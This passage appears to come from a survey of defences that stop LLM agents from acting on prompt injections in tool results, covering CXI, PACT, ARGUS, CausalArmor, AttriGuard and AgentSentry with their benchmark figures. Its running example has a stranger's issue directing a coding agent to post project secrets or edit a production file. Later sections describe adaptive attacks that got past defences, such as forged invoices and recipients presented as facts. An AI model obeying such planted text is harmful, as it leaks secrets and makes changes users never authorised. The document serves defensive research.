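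### How far these systems are in use

In August 2026, an author at the security company Sophos wrote in the trade publication SC World that no mainstream harness, including Claude Code, Cursor and Gemini CLI, had adopted CaMeL or the split between a privileged and a quarantined model. That appears to be true of the products people use by default, but developers can already switch on some of these methods.

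Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES was available in Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. The FIDES integration is experimental, off by default, and available only in Python. Microsoft has also worked with GitHub on an experimental setting for GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent. The setting tracks a context label and applies policies to selected GitHub tools, but it doesn't cover all tools or other tool servers.

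The labels are still coarse. GitHub's tool server labels files and issues from public repositories as untrusted and those from private repositories as trusted. An employee's careless note in a private repository therefore counts as more trustworthy than a maintainer's code in a public one.

Defaults also matter, because developers will forget to label some tools. Microsoft said in its announcement that FIDES treats an unlabelled tool as trusted. According to its documentation, the default for unlabelled tool results is now untrusted, which is safer but likely to block more work.

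Microsoft's demonstration of FIDES closely resembles the running example. A stranger reports a failed build and adds a request to post the project's secrets. The agent can read the secrets file, but FIDES then blocks the public comment because the context is private. FIDES would also block an attempt to overwrite a configuration file, because the file-writing tool doesn't accept untrusted input. But it would block the legitimate repair for the same reason, since the agent has read the untrusted issue. Developers can set FIDES to require the user's approval instead of blocking the action, but the maintainer then gets a prompt for every file the agent tries to fix.

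## Deciding which source may fix which part of an action

A single tool call can include some choices that a stranger's text should be allowed to influence and others that only the maintainer should make. In the running example, the build log is the best evidence of which file failed, so it should help determine which file the agent edits. But a log should not determine which tool the agent uses, mark a change as approved or trigger a second write to a production system, as Santos-Grueiro argues in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026). If the system gives the whole call one trust label, it must either block the repair as untrusted because the agent read the log, or trust the call and let text in the log determine any part of it.

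Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, prove that any monitor that gives each tool one label and makes one decision per call will be unable to separate some honest calls from hijacked ones. In their example, a user asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to the user's boss. The page has to determine the body of the email, but an attacker could write the page so that it also determines the recipient. Both the honest call and the hijacked one contain an untrusted argument, so a monitor that treats the email tool as sensitive blocks both, and one that doesn't treat it as sensitive allows both.

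### Authority and endorsement

A source has *influence* when it changes what the agent does, and *authority* when it has the right to decide an action or one part of it. The stranger's issue influences the source code repair, as the maintainer wanted, but it has no authority over the release target. A system can try to record influence, but authority depends on a policy that somebody has to write.

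*Endorsement* lets a program use a value from an untrusted source for one stated purpose after checking it. For example, a program could take a file name from the build log, check that the file exists in the source directory, and accept the name as the path for this one edit. The file name would still count as coming from the log, and the program would not trust it for anything else.

Santos-Grueiro calls it *authority laundering* when a value gains authority without such a step. Suppose the issue contains the sentence "ops has approved this", the agent summarises it as "status: approved", and the harness copies that word into the approval field of a tool call. The call would pass a format check because "approved" is a valid entry for that field.

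Repetition can also make a value look more trustworthy than its original source. If the issue recommends a server and the agent looks it up, the server's name then appears in the result of an ordinary tool call. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) describes a system, SARA, that doesn't count such repetition as authority. If a value first appeared in text that prompted an action, it needs separate support from the user's request, even if it reappears later in the history.

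### The rules of Context-to-Execution Integrity

Context-to-Execution Integrity, or CXI, which Santos-Grueiro published in July 2026, checks authority just before an action takes effect. It distinguishes five kinds of state:

- *Trusted state* (*T*) includes the user's request, the policy and the record of approvals.
- *Writable context* (*W*) is anything an attacker could write or influence, such as the issue and the log.
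- A *typed release* (*D*) is a value from writable context that trusted code has endorsed for one particular field.
- *Opaque data* (*O*) is untrusted text that the agent may copy, for instance into a comment, but that has no authority there.
- A *protected field* (*X*) is a part of the call that selects, authorises or controls its effect.

The rule for fields is

*W* ↛ *X* unless *W* → *D*<sub>authorised</sub> → *X*.

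Writable context may determine a protected field only through a typed release for that field. The same applies to the *invocation*, meaning the decision to make the call at all, to repeat it or to schedule it:

*W* ↛ Invoke unless *W* → *D*<sub>call</sub> → Invoke.

The second rule is necessary because a call can be harmful even if every field in it is legitimate. For example, a stranger could get the agent to repeat an approved release with the same arguments.

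For both rules, CXI tracks what influenced a choice as well as where the text came from. A tool's name always comes from a trusted list, but if the issue led the agent to pick that tool, CXI treats the choice as coming from the issue.

A model that read the issue and then wrote the whole call would taint every field. CXI therefore has the model generate each protected field separately, from a prompt that contains only trusted state and the values released for that field. When the model runs on a provider's servers, one step extracts typed facts from the untrusted text, and another fills in the fields without seeing that text.

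### Six steps to an action

CXI admits an action in six steps:

1. It converts the proposed call into a standard form, the *action manifest*, which records the exact action and the state of the project it applies to.
2. It checks each protected field. Everything that influenced the field must be trusted or released for it, and at least one of those sources must authorise the actual value.
3. It checks that any contents the sink will interpret, such as a patch, have exactly the effect that was authorised.
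4. It looks for a permission to make this call, tied to the same manifest.
5. It uses up that permission in exchange for a lease, which allows the action to run.
6. It runs the action through the guarded tool.

CXI blocks an action if any part of it changes after the checks, because the action no longer matches its manifest. It also blocks an action if any field is missing from the policy or has unknown sources.

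Suppose the maintainers in the running example write a policy for build repairs that allows edits only in the source directory. The parts of the agent's work would then have these sources of authority:

| Part of the action | What may decide it | What the issue and the log may contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and operation | The policy for build repairs | Nothing |
| Path | A file path that trusted code has checked | `src/parser.c`, but not `deploy/production.yaml` |
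| New contents of the file | An authorisation of the exact change | Facts that help the agent write the repair |
| Approval status | The maintainers' record of approvals | Nothing, even if the issue claims approval |
| Whether the edit runs, and how often | A permission that CXI uses up | Nothing |
| Text of the comment | The agent, as opaque data | Quotations |

The deployment edit fails because its path is outside the source directory. If the maintainer had asked for that edit, the request would be trusted state and could authorise the path, even though the agent had also read the issue. A context label would be the same in both cases.

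CXI could also handle the migration guide from the previous section. The maintainers could let the guide determine one named setting in the deployment file, for this upgrade only. But they would have to know which setting the guide needs, or the agent would have to stop and ask.

Opaque data keeps its record of origin because it can become writable context again. For example, some projects run bots that act on commands in comments, and such a bot may read a comment that quotes the issue.

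### When the contents are the action

Checking fields is not enough for a patch, a database command or a build file, because their effects depend mostly on their contents. A patch may edit a permitted file and still add a script that runs whenever someone installs the project. An SQL command may go to the right database but delete the wrong rows.

A rule that untrusted text must not influence the contents would make the task impossible, since the agent writes the repair from what it learned in the issue and the log. CXI instead requires authorisation of the exact effect. Trusted code called an adapter works out what the sink would do with the contents:

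- For a patch, the adapter records the version of the project it applies to, the old and new contents of each file, and any changes to permissions, links and names.
- For SQL, it records the parsed command and its parameters, the structure of the database, the role under which the command runs, and what it may change.
- For a shell command, trusted code assembles the command, its directory and its environment, and sets limits on its access to files, processes and the network.

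Applying the same patch to a different version of the project is a different effect and needs a new authorisation, much as the approvals discussed earlier lapse when a relevant fact changes.

Santos-Grueiro's adapter for code repositories rejects forbidden paths, links that lead outside the project, install scripts, and changes that switch off automatic tests. It doesn't check whether the repair is good. If the issue led the agent to weaken a password check in a permitted source file, CXI would stop the change only if the adapter had a rule against it; otherwise, a reviewer would have to catch it.

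### Results for CXI

The agent safely completed the repository task in 231 of 400 attempts. Of the other 169, 73 produced output that CXI could not parse, 61 had no authorisation for their effect, and 35 ran with authorisation but did not solve the task. No action ran in any attempt without the required authority over its fields, effect and invocation.

Santos-Grueiro also ran 720 AgentDojo episodes across six setups, and 199 were completed safely. Only some of the setups used the complete check, so 199 out of 720 is not CXI's completion rate. CXI admitted 204 actions in these episodes, again with no observed escapes.

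The models often proposed actions that CXI had to refuse. Of the 240 actions they wrote freely, 45 included a field without authority and 16 were calls that should not have happened. In a harder test, where they chose between permitted and forbidden actions, they chose a forbidden field in 196 of 300 cases.

As with COMMITGATE, the absence of escapes shows that the software enforced its policies, not that the policies were right. Writing the policies was difficult even for CXI's designer. An audit of 24 tools with 149 fields in total initially found 18 problems, including approvals in ordinary language and contents that should have been marked as having effects.

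According to Santos-Grueiro, CXI does not ensure that the work is correct, that the adapters catch every dangerous effect, or that an outside service carries out each action exactly once. It assumes that the harness is sound and that no tool bypasses the check. With hosted models, it can't verify what happens inside the provider's system.

### PACT: a rule for each kind of argument

Fan and colleagues' PACT has a simpler rule that covers only the arguments of a call. It gives each argument one of six roles. A *target* is a destination, such as a recipient or a web address. A *command* is something to run, and a *credential* is a secret. *Content* is the text the call carries. A *selector* picks out an object, and a *control* changes how the tool behaves.

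Every value *v* has a tag with three parts: its sources *O*(*v*), its level of trust *τ*(*v*), and any checks it still has to pass. Trust levels combine like the labels in the previous section, and the result keeps every source and outstanding check. PACT allows a call only if every argument *v*<sub>i</sub> meets the conditions for its role, including

*τ*(*v*<sub>i</sub>) ≥ *τ*<sub>i</sub><sup>min</sup> and *O*(*v*<sub>i</sub>) ∩ *F*<sub>i</sub> = ∅,

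where *τ*<sub>i</sub><sup>min</sup> is the minimum trust for that argument and *F*<sub>i</sub> is the set of forbidden sources. An email's body can therefore come from a web page while its recipient can't. PACT also has a form of endorsement. A trusted procedure can issue a certificate that settles one failed check, for one role, without erasing the value's sources.

PACT made no mistakes in 17 test scenarios when Fan and colleagues supplied the correct source of every value. In a related test, the share of attacks it blocked fell from 100% to 80% when they stopped it from tracking sources across several calls, because untrusted values could then pass through an intermediate step.

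In practice, software has to infer both the roles and the sources. On 20 real tools, PACT's software got 87.1% of the roles and 77.4% of the sources right. Using these inferences, PACT completed 38.1% to 46.4% of the harmless tasks in AgentDojo with the three strongest of five models, compared with 28.9% to 30.9% for CaMeL and 46.4% to 59.8% without a defence. Neither PACT nor CaMeL let an attack through. But only one to three of the 27 attacks had succeeded against these models without a defence, so the test is better evidence that PACT preserves useful work than that it stops attacks. CaMeL also completed few tasks in *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), about 13%, while keeping attack success between 1.0% and 1.7%.

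Mistaking a target for content is a particularly dangerous role error, because the strict check then never runs. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) found that, in a sample of 150 arguments from outside tools, its own software missed 25.9% of those that carry authority. Its main experiments avoid this by having the roles declared along with each tool, which is safer but requires someone to declare them for every tool.

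PACT does not cover attacks in which the agent picks a dangerous tool and calls it with trusted values, or attacks through harmful content in a permitted field. CXI's rules for invocations and effects deal with these cases. Out of 20 attack cases, CXI stopped all 20 and an imitation of role-based checking stopped 12, though Santos-Grueiro wrote the cases to test CXI and did not test PACT itself.

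### ARGUS: judging the evidence for an action

Users sometimes deliberately leave the important choices to a document. If someone asks an agent to pay the latest electricity bill, for example, the bill has to supply both the amount and the account. PACT would classify the account as a target and would not accept it from an outside document without a certificate.

Weng, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *ARGUS*, address such tasks by checking whether the evidence justifies the action. Their system builds a graph of what the agent has read and done, and uses small model-based checkers to judge it:

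1. When the agent reads something, one checker divides it into benign passages and anomalous ones, such as an unsupported demand for a service charge in a bill.
2. When the agent proposes a change, a second checker finds the passages that support each argument.
3. If any support is anomalous, a third checker decides whether the benign passages alone would justify the same argument.
4. A final checker compares the whole action with three limits that ARGUS derived from the user's request at the start.

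Weng and colleagues tested ARGUS on 320 attacks in which the planted text fitted the task. ARGUS cut the attack success rate from 28.8% to 3.8%, while completion of harmless tasks fell only from 92.5% to 87.5%. When people who knew exactly how ARGUS worked rewrote the attacks, 5.9% succeeded. These attacks worked best in messages between agents, where 15% succeeded, because such messages normally contain claims about what somebody wants.

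ARGUS is therefore much more flexible than a fixed rule, but it depends on models' judgement of what looks legitimate. One successful attack used a forged invoice that made the attacker's account the only one available, so the payment followed correctly from false evidence. Similarly, if the stranger's issue gives a plausible technical reason why the deployment file causes the build failure, ARGUS might accept the edit as part of the repair the maintainer requested. CXI's path rule would refuse the edit whatever the reason.

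### Agent-Sentry: asking the model for its sources

PACT and ARGUS both have to work out where an argument came from. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) has the agent's own model report the source of every argument with each tool call, along with whether it copied, derived or generated the value. The harness removes these reports before it runs the tool.

Agent-Sentry then applies up to three checks. The first compares the pattern of calls and sources with patterns from earlier legitimate and malicious runs. If the result is unclear, the second checks whether sensitive values, such as recipients, have appeared in legitimate runs and come from a trusted source this time. A second model decides any remaining cases.

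Checking a value's source helps where a list of permitted values can't. In one set of tests, the same email address is a proper recipient in some tasks and the attacker's chosen recipient in others, so a list has to allow it in all of these tasks or none.

In the headline result of Sequeira and colleagues, Agent-Sentry blocked 94.3% of successful attacks and allowed 95.1% of harmless runs when tested on the same runs they had fitted it to. On runs kept out of the fitting, the same version blocked 93.2% and allowed 87.1%. A version that learned from a larger, different collection blocked 90.9% and allowed only 64.4%, so the system may need examples close to the work it will supervise.

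A more basic objection is that planted text which can mislead the model about what to do may also mislead it about its sources. For example, an attacker could try to make the model falsely attribute a value to the user. Agent-Sentry checks whether a value that the model reports copying from a trusted source appears there, and searches untrusted text for it too. This can catch a false report about an account number, but a value the model has reworded or worked out may not match any text. Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that their checks only reduce dependence on the model's reports. Their tests used standard attacks, none of which aimed to falsify the reports.

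*ToolFence* (2026) uses a controller, a program outside the model, to label each argument as coming from the user, a named tool or the model itself, rather than relying on the model to report this. A second model then uses the labels to judge the call. It accepts a value from a tool only if the user asked for that kind of value from that source, and treats "from the model" as a reason to refuse a sensitive argument. This is harder to manipulate than self-reporting, but when the model produces a value after reading several sources, the label shows only that the value came from the model.

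### An attack adapted to the defence

Most of these results come from attacks that were not written with the defence in mind. This matters because many defences that rely on the model to recognise or resist planted text looked strong on fixed tests, but attackers who knew the defence broke most of a group of 12, with success rates above 90%. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, June 2026) examined whether a defence outside the model would do better.

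They tested Progent, which checks the name and arguments of each tool call against a set of rules. The checking is ordinary software, but a language model writes the rules and can widen them during a task. The adaptive attack targeted that model. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, working on banking, Slack and office tasks from AgentDojo. The results are averages over three runs:

| Setup | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack |
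|---|---|---|
| No defence, standard attack | 25.8% | 45.2% |
| Progent, standard attack | 4.2% | 27.1% |
| Progent, adaptive attack | 2.6% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack did no better than the standard one, which is encouraging but weak evidence. Narisetty and colleagues wrote only one adaptive attack by hand, and they suspect that adapting it made it less persuasive to the agent. No attack succeeded on the office tasks, even without Progent, so the comparison depends on the other two groups of tasks. Narisetty and colleagues also work for a company that builds security tools of this type.

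They did not test an attack that uses only actions the rules already permit. The deployment edit is one example if the rules let the agent edit any file in the project. Progent would allow the edit because the tool and path are both permitted, and it would have no record of who suggested the change.

### What a monitor can know about the model's reasoning

Narisetty and colleagues suggest adding a record of sources to monitors like Progent, which developers can attach to an existing agent without changing it. They leave open whether this can work. Such a monitor has access to the model's inputs and the tool calls it produces, but not to how the inputs led to those calls.

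Suppose the maintainer asks the agent to publish a test version and lets it choose the server. The project's documentation lists two servers, the stranger recommends one of them in their issue, and the agent chooses that one. The server's name appears in a trusted file, so a monitor that matches text would attribute the choice to the documentation. But the agent may have chosen it because of the stranger's recommendation. The monitor can't determine whether it did, because the inputs and the tool call would be the same either way.

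*Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (2026) improves on text matching by tracing the chain of facts needed to derive each argument, so a value isn't justified merely because it appears somewhere in the context. This helps when the value requires such a chain. In the server example, however, each source fully justifies the choice on its own. The trace would show that the choice could be justified without the issue, but not that the model made the choice without relying on it.

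Examining a model's activations does not yet show which source determined its choice either. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) trained probes that identified the marked source of a text from the activations of four open models, with accuracy between 97.5% and 100%. But further tests on two of the models showed that the probes were detecting the wording of the source markers, not a general representation of where text came from. Even a perfect probe would show only that the model had encoded the source, not that the source determined its choice.

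A monitor can still establish which sources could *not* have influenced a choice if it controls what the model reads. If the prompt for the server field leaves out the issue and everything derived from it, the issue can't affect the answer. CXI relies on this, and its strictest version starts each protected field from a fresh prompt. The harness needs a list of the protected fields in advance, and the maintainer has to accept that the agent will choose the server without the stranger's advice, even if the advice was good.

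## Finding which source caused an action

In the server example, a single run cannot show whether the stranger's recommendation made a difference, but the harness can test this by removing the issue and running the agent several more times. If the agent still chooses the same server every time, the recommendation probably didn't matter. If the agent chooses the other server half the time, the recommendation probably did matter.

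In *causal attribution*, a program estimates a source's influence on an action by changing or removing the source and checking whether the model still proposes the action. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) applies the idea to finished runs to find the step that caused a failure. The systems in this section apply it before an action takes effect.

Origin labels need no extra runs, but they record only possible influence, so they mark everything the agent writes after reading the issue. Causal attribution can distinguish the edits that depended on the issue from those that didn't, but it requires extra model calls, and the estimate can be wrong. For example, if the project's documentation also recommended the stranger's server, the agent might still choose that server if either recommendation were removed. Removing them one at a time would then suggest that neither had any influence.

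### CausalArmor: removing one source at a time

In *CausalArmor* (2026), Kim, Parmar and colleagues test only *privileged* actions, meaning those that could do serious or irreversible harm, such as sending a message or running a command. They expect the user's request to influence such an action most in normal work, and a piece of untrusted text to influence it most in an attack.

Let *Y* be the proposed call, *C* everything the model has read, and *X* either the user's request or one tool result. The influence of *X* is

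Δ<sub>X</sub> = log *P*(*Y* | *C*) − log *P*(*Y* | *C* without *X*).

This is the drop in the log probability of the call when CausalArmor removes *X*. Long calls tend to produce larger differences, so CausalArmor divides by the number of tokens in the call, giving δ<sub>X</sub> = Δ<sub>X</sub> / |*Y*|. It flags a tool result *S* if

δ<sub>S</sub> > δ<sub>U</sub> − τ,

where *U* is the user's request and τ is an adjustable margin. At τ = 0, it flags any tool result with more influence than the user. A higher τ flags more.

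Suppose the agent in the running example proposes the deployment edit in a call of 20 tokens, with these invented log probabilities:

| What the model reads | Log probability of the call | Influence of the missing source | Influence per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | −4 | – | – |
| Everything except the maintainer's request | −6 | 2 | 0.10 |
| Everything except the issue | −24 | 20 | 1.00 |
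| Everything except the build log | −5 | 1 | 0.05 |

At τ = 0, CausalArmor flags the issue, because 1.00 is greater than the threshold of 0.10, but does not flag the build log. At τ = 0.06, the threshold falls to 0.04 and CausalArmor flags the log too.

When CausalArmor flags text, it has a second model rewrite the text to remove instructions and keep relevant facts, rather than blocking the action. It also deletes the reasoning the agent produced after the flagged text came in, since that reasoning may already be based on the attacker's claims. The agent then proposes an action again, and CausalArmor runs it without a second check. Without the deletion step, the average attack success rate rose from 0.29% to 1.75%.

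Commercial providers often don't supply the probabilities this method needs, so a small open model, Gemma 3 12B, calculates them in place of the agent's own model. Strictly speaking, the scores show what influences Gemma rather than the agent's model. Kim and colleagues justify the substitution by showing that the resulting defence stops attacks.

They also derive a bound on the chance that an attack succeeds in a task of *T* steps with *m* possible malicious actions:

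Pr(success) ≤ *T* · *m* · e<sup>−(β + γ)</sup>.

Here β measures how strongly the model prefers the authorised action once the untrusted text is gone, and γ measures how much the rewriting adds to that preference. With ten steps and five malicious actions, the bound is about 0.2% if β + γ is 10, but it exceeds 100% if β + γ is 3. Kim and colleagues did not estimate γ directly. The bound also assumes that the rewriting worked, which a capable attacker would try to prevent.

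On AgentDojo, between 0% and 0.62% of attacks succeeded against CausalArmor, across three kinds of attack and three models. Without a defence, the range was 2.3% to 32.5%. With CausalArmor, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed more of the harmless tasks (56.3%, up from 53.6%), but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 89.4% to 82.5% and Gemini 3 Pro from 92.8% to 86.6%. These tasks took 22% to 30% longer.

A harder test used DoomArena, in which an attacking model reads the conversation and rewrites a shop's product catalogue in response. With Gemini 3 Pro, CausalArmor cut attack success from 88.9% to 3.7%, while completion of harmless tasks fell from 73.6% to 71.0%. Kim and colleagues concede that an attacker could in theory spread an instruction across enough sources that none exceeds the threshold. They argue that this is hard in practice because some piece of text usually has to trigger the action.

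### AttriGuard: weakening instructions and keeping the facts

Removing the whole issue also removes the bug report, so the agent might stop proposing the legitimate repair as well. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, which they presented at the USENIX Security conference, try to remove only the text's power to direct the agent. Their ideal measure for a call *c* is its *control effect*,

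CE(*c*) = log *p*(*c*) − log *p*<sub>0</sub>(*c*),

where *p* is the call's probability in the ordinary run. *p*<sub>0</sub> is its probability when outside text still provides information but can no longer steer the agent. AttriGuard cannot compute this exactly. Instead, a model rewrites each tool result, and AttriGuard checks whether the agent would still make the call.

The rewriting has up to three stages, shown here on text that the stranger might have written:

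| Stage | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Turn structured data into sentences | `{"setting": "target", "value": "server-2"}` | The setting is "target" and its value is "server-2". |
| Turn commands into reports | You should change the release target. | The text states that someone should change the release target. |
| Weaken claims of necessity | The build will fail without this change. | The text claims that this change is relevant to the build. |

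At each step, AttriGuard runs the agent a second time on the rewritten results. It keeps the agent's earlier actions exactly as they were, so that small differences between the runs don't accumulate. It then tests each proposed call:

1. If the second run doesn't use the same tool, AttriGuard blocks the call.
2. If the second run makes the same call with the same arguments, the call goes ahead.
3. If the tool matches but the arguments differ, a model acting as judge decides whether the call fits the user's task.

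After a block, the agent receives an empty result and a warning to keep to the user's task.

The agent still does its real work from the original text. When He and colleagues had the agent work only from the rewritten text, GPT-4.1-mini completed 61.8% of harmless tasks instead of 70.6%, because the rewriting can damage details that the agent needs.

Four standard attacks on AgentDojo all failed against AttriGuard, with both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. With AttriGuard, Gemini completed 67.4% of harmless tasks, up from 57.6%, while Llama completed 54.4%, down from 59.8%. Under attack, the average task took almost three times as long as without a defence, rising from 11 to 32 seconds with Gemini and from 14 to 41 seconds with Llama.

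He and colleagues also ran an automated attacker that knew how AttriGuard worked and had 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. It succeeded in 6.6% of the cases with Gemini and 9.8% with Llama. The same attacker succeeded in 82% of the cases with Gemini against MELON, an earlier defence that also re-runs the agent. All the successful attacks on AttriGuard aimed to get the agent to visit a certain website. The attacker only had to mention that the site had more information, and the agent visited it as a sensible part of its task, so there was no command for AttriGuard to weaken.

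### AgentSentry: re-running the step when a tool returns

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSentry*, test the agent's next step each time a tool returns a result. Their system, first described in February, is unrelated to the similarly named Agent-Sentry, which asks the model to report its sources. It compares up to four versions of the step, none of which can change anything outside:

| | Original tool result | Tool result with suspicious words removed |
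|---|---|---|
| The user's real request | Version 1 | Version 2 |
| A fixed test question in its place | Version 3 | Version 4 |

The test question has the model check whether the tool result contains words meant to control the agent and, if so, identify those words and the action they call for. AgentSentry removes those words to produce the second column.

Let *a* be the action the agent is about to take and *b* the action that the suspicious words call for. Let *p*<sub>i</sub> be the share of runs of version *i* that propose a given action. AgentSentry mainly relies on two differences:

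*S*<sup>L</sup> = *p*<sub>1</sub>(*a*) − *p*<sub>2</sub>(*a*) and *S*<sup>M</sup> = *p*<sub>3</sub>(*b*) − *p*<sub>4</sub>(*b*).

If *S*<sup>L</sup> is positive, the agent's next action depends on the suspicious words even though the user's request is still present. If *S*<sup>M</sup> is positive, those words account for the action that the test question revealed. AgentSentry raises an alarm if both are positive. In the experiments, it ran each version only once, so each share was 0 or 1.

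In one test, a user wanted to schedule a lunch, and a calendar entry contained planted instructions to read the user's unread email, forward it to an attacker and delete the sent message. *S*<sup>M</sup> was 1 after each of the first two tool results. But the agent's next actions were to look up a contact and then create the lunch event, which it would have done even without the planted words, so *S*<sup>L</sup> was 0. After the third result, the agent proposed reading the unread email. It no longer proposed this when AgentSentry removed the planted words, so *S*<sup>L</sup> became 1 and AgentSentry withheld the action. The agent continued from the cleaned text and finished scheduling the lunch.

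AgentSentry can also raise an alarm when the scores change over three consecutive tool results, or when the agent proposes an action that the test question earlier linked to planted text. This helps detect instructions that take effect only later.

With AgentSentry, none of the 949 attacks on AgentDojo succeeded against GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo or Qwen3-Max, and the agents completed 76.1% of tasks under attack on average. Much of that completion rate depends on letting the agent continue after an alarm. On the office tasks, Qwen3-Max completed 92.3% under attack, but only 55.4% when AgentSentry stopped it at each alarm. AgentSentry also made Qwen3-Max slower on harmless tasks, which took 38 seconds instead of 17 and used two and a half times as many tokens.

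Longer tasks were harder to defend. In 96 tests with delayed, stored or scattered instructions, 11 attacks succeeded. Zhang and colleagues also designed attacks against particular parts of AgentSentry. Nineteen worked on an undefended agent, and two of those still worked with AgentSentry. In both, the tool result listed the attacker's address as the recipient, as if it were a fact, and contained no order for AgentSentry to remove.

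### The three methods in the same tests

Zhang and colleagues also ran CausalArmor and AttriGuard on their AgentDojo tests. The table gives the range across the three models. An "intervention" is a case where the defence wrongly acted on a harmless task.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Harmless tasks completed | Harmless tasks with an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
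| None | 26.2–38.9% | 40.2–57.7% | 72.2–85.6% | – |
| CausalArmor | 12.0–13.0% | 48.1–55.9% | 68.0–71.1% | 45.4–66.0% |
| AttriGuard | 1.5–7.3% | 67.7–74.9% | 71.1–76.3% | 20.6–25.8% |
| AgentSentry | 0% | 71.7–82.5% | 75.3–80.4% | 2.1–5.2% |

CausalArmor and AttriGuard did much worse in these tests than in their designers' own. The models and some of the attacks were different, and Zhang and colleagues had an interest in the result, so the ranking needs independent confirmation. All the models also date from 2025 or earlier.

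The last column shows that CausalArmor acted on about half of the harmless tasks or more, which suggests that the influence score often flags ordinary work as an attack. Most of these tasks didn't fail as a result, because CausalArmor rewrites text rather than blocking actions.

### One transfer, two possible sources

*Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, August 2026) explains why this can happen. Suppose a user asks an agent to transfer money to Alice. The user may include Alice's account number, or the agent may have to look it up with a banking tool. The user has authorised the same transfer in both cases. But in the second, the model can hardly write the correct account number without the lookup result, so removing that result makes the call far less likely. The lookup therefore has a strong influence on the transfer under CausalArmor's formula.

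An attacker who gets the agent to pay Mallory instead also relies on text from a tool. The influence score can be similar even though the user never authorised that payment, because the score does not measure authority.

Ahad and colleagues built 24 matched cases, six for each of four actions: sending money, sending email, adding someone to a calendar event and adding someone to Slack. In each case, they kept the action and the user's permission the same and moved one required value from the user's request to a legitimate tool result. They scored each action by subtracting the untrusted text's influence from the user's, so a lower score makes the action look more like an attack. They also scored an unauthorised version of each action, such as the payment to Mallory.

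| Change | Average change in score, Llama 3.3 70B | Average change in score, Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| The required value comes from a tool instead of the user | −1.18 | −1.01 |
| The action becomes unauthorised | −0.53 | −0.46 |

The harmless change moved the score towards "attack" in all 24 cases with both scoring models. At τ = 0, it turned at least one "allow" into a "flag" in 20 cases with Llama and 18 with Gemma. Unauthorised actions scored closer to "attack" on average, so the score does contain information about attacks. But where a value came from typically affected the score more than whether the user had authorised the action.

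Adjusting the threshold doesn't solve this, because CausalArmor's rule could only avoid flagging any authorised action by missing 75% of the unauthorised ones with Llama and 62.5% with Gemma.

### Adding a judge that knows the rules

A system could use attribution only to find the relevant text and leave the decision to another model. The monitor in *AgentWatcher* (2026) first picks out the small part of the context that most influenced the action. A second model then reads that part, along with the user's task and the action, and uses a set of written rules to decide whether the text contains a planted instruction. Because the second model has much less to read, it needs less compute and is more accurate.

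The monitor worked fairly well when the outside text agreed with the user, flagging 21 of the 24 unauthorised actions and only four of the 24 authorised ones. But when the outside text contained a conflicting instruction, it flagged all 24 actions of both kinds. It detected that the text was suspicious, but not that the agent had ignored it and done what the user asked.

In a separate test on 200 inputs, enabling the monitor reduced attack success from 16% to 0% and task completion from 60% to 28%.

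### Why AttriGuard blocked more authorised actions

AttriGuard should have an advantage with Alice's account number, because its rewriting is meant to preserve facts. Ahad and colleagues gave it the authorised and unauthorised actions from the 24 cases, 240 times each:

| What happened | Authorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|
| The second run made the identical call, so it went ahead | 70 of 240 | 138 of 240 |
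| The call went to the judge | 169 of 240 | 101 of 240 |
| The judge blocked it | 112 of 169 (66.3%) | 86 of 101 (85.1%) |
| AttriGuard blocked it overall | 113 of 240 (47.1%) | 87 of 240 (36.3%) |

The judge was stricter with unauthorised actions, but fewer of them reached it. The second run had often produced the same call, and AttriGuard counts an identical call as evidence that the user's request supports it. Ahad and colleagues did not establish whether the conflicting instruction had survived the rewriting and caused these repeated calls.

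Nearly half of these authorised actions failed a test designed to let them through. However, the figures do not prove that AttriGuard generally blocks authorised actions more often than unauthorised ones. The 480 decisions come from only 24 cases, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 36.3 percentage points fewer blocks of unauthorised actions to 14.6 points more.

### What happened when the agent could continue

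The same team also ran AttriGuard on 14 complete tasks, with five repeats in each setting. This table gives the number of runs, out of 70, that ended in each outcome:

| Added outside text | Unauthorised outcome, AttriGuard off | Unauthorised outcome, AttriGuard on | Authorised outcome, AttriGuard off | Authorised outcome, AttriGuard on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 41 | 35 |
| Text that agrees with the user | 0 | 0 | 60 | 52 |
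| Text that conflicts with the user | 17 | 2 | 38 | 47 |

With conflicting text, AttriGuard cut the rate of the unauthorised outcome from 24.3% to 2.9%. This is consistent with the earlier result because the tests measured different things. The earlier test gave AttriGuard a fixed action and counted its decisions, whereas here the agent chose its own actions and could try again after a block.

The second attempt made a large difference. In the runs with conflicting text, AttriGuard blocked 13 unauthorised proposals, and in 12 of those cases the agent went on to do what the user had asked. It also blocked nine authorised proposals, and the user never got the authorised result in any of those cases. AttriGuard can therefore prevent most attacks and still stop legitimate work. Ahad and colleagues had expected AttriGuard to reduce authorised outcomes more when the outside text conflicted with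 the user, but the opposite happened. The increase from 38 to 47 could be due to chance.

The tested version of AttriGuard also had a flaw. If its own intervention caused a step to return only empty results, the next group of calls could run without a check. Of 168 privileged calls, 18 ran unchecked this way, and two of those had the unauthorised effect. Only two protected runs ended in that outcome, so the flaw probably explains both. A small change to the code restored the check.

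### How far the objection reaches

The 24 cases isolate one cause, but they don't show how often it matters in ordinary use. Ahad and colleagues also found the same pattern in 25 harmless tasks from an existing benchmark. The user's request had the most influence in 75% of decisions when the user supplied the necessary value, but in 17% when the agent had to look it up.

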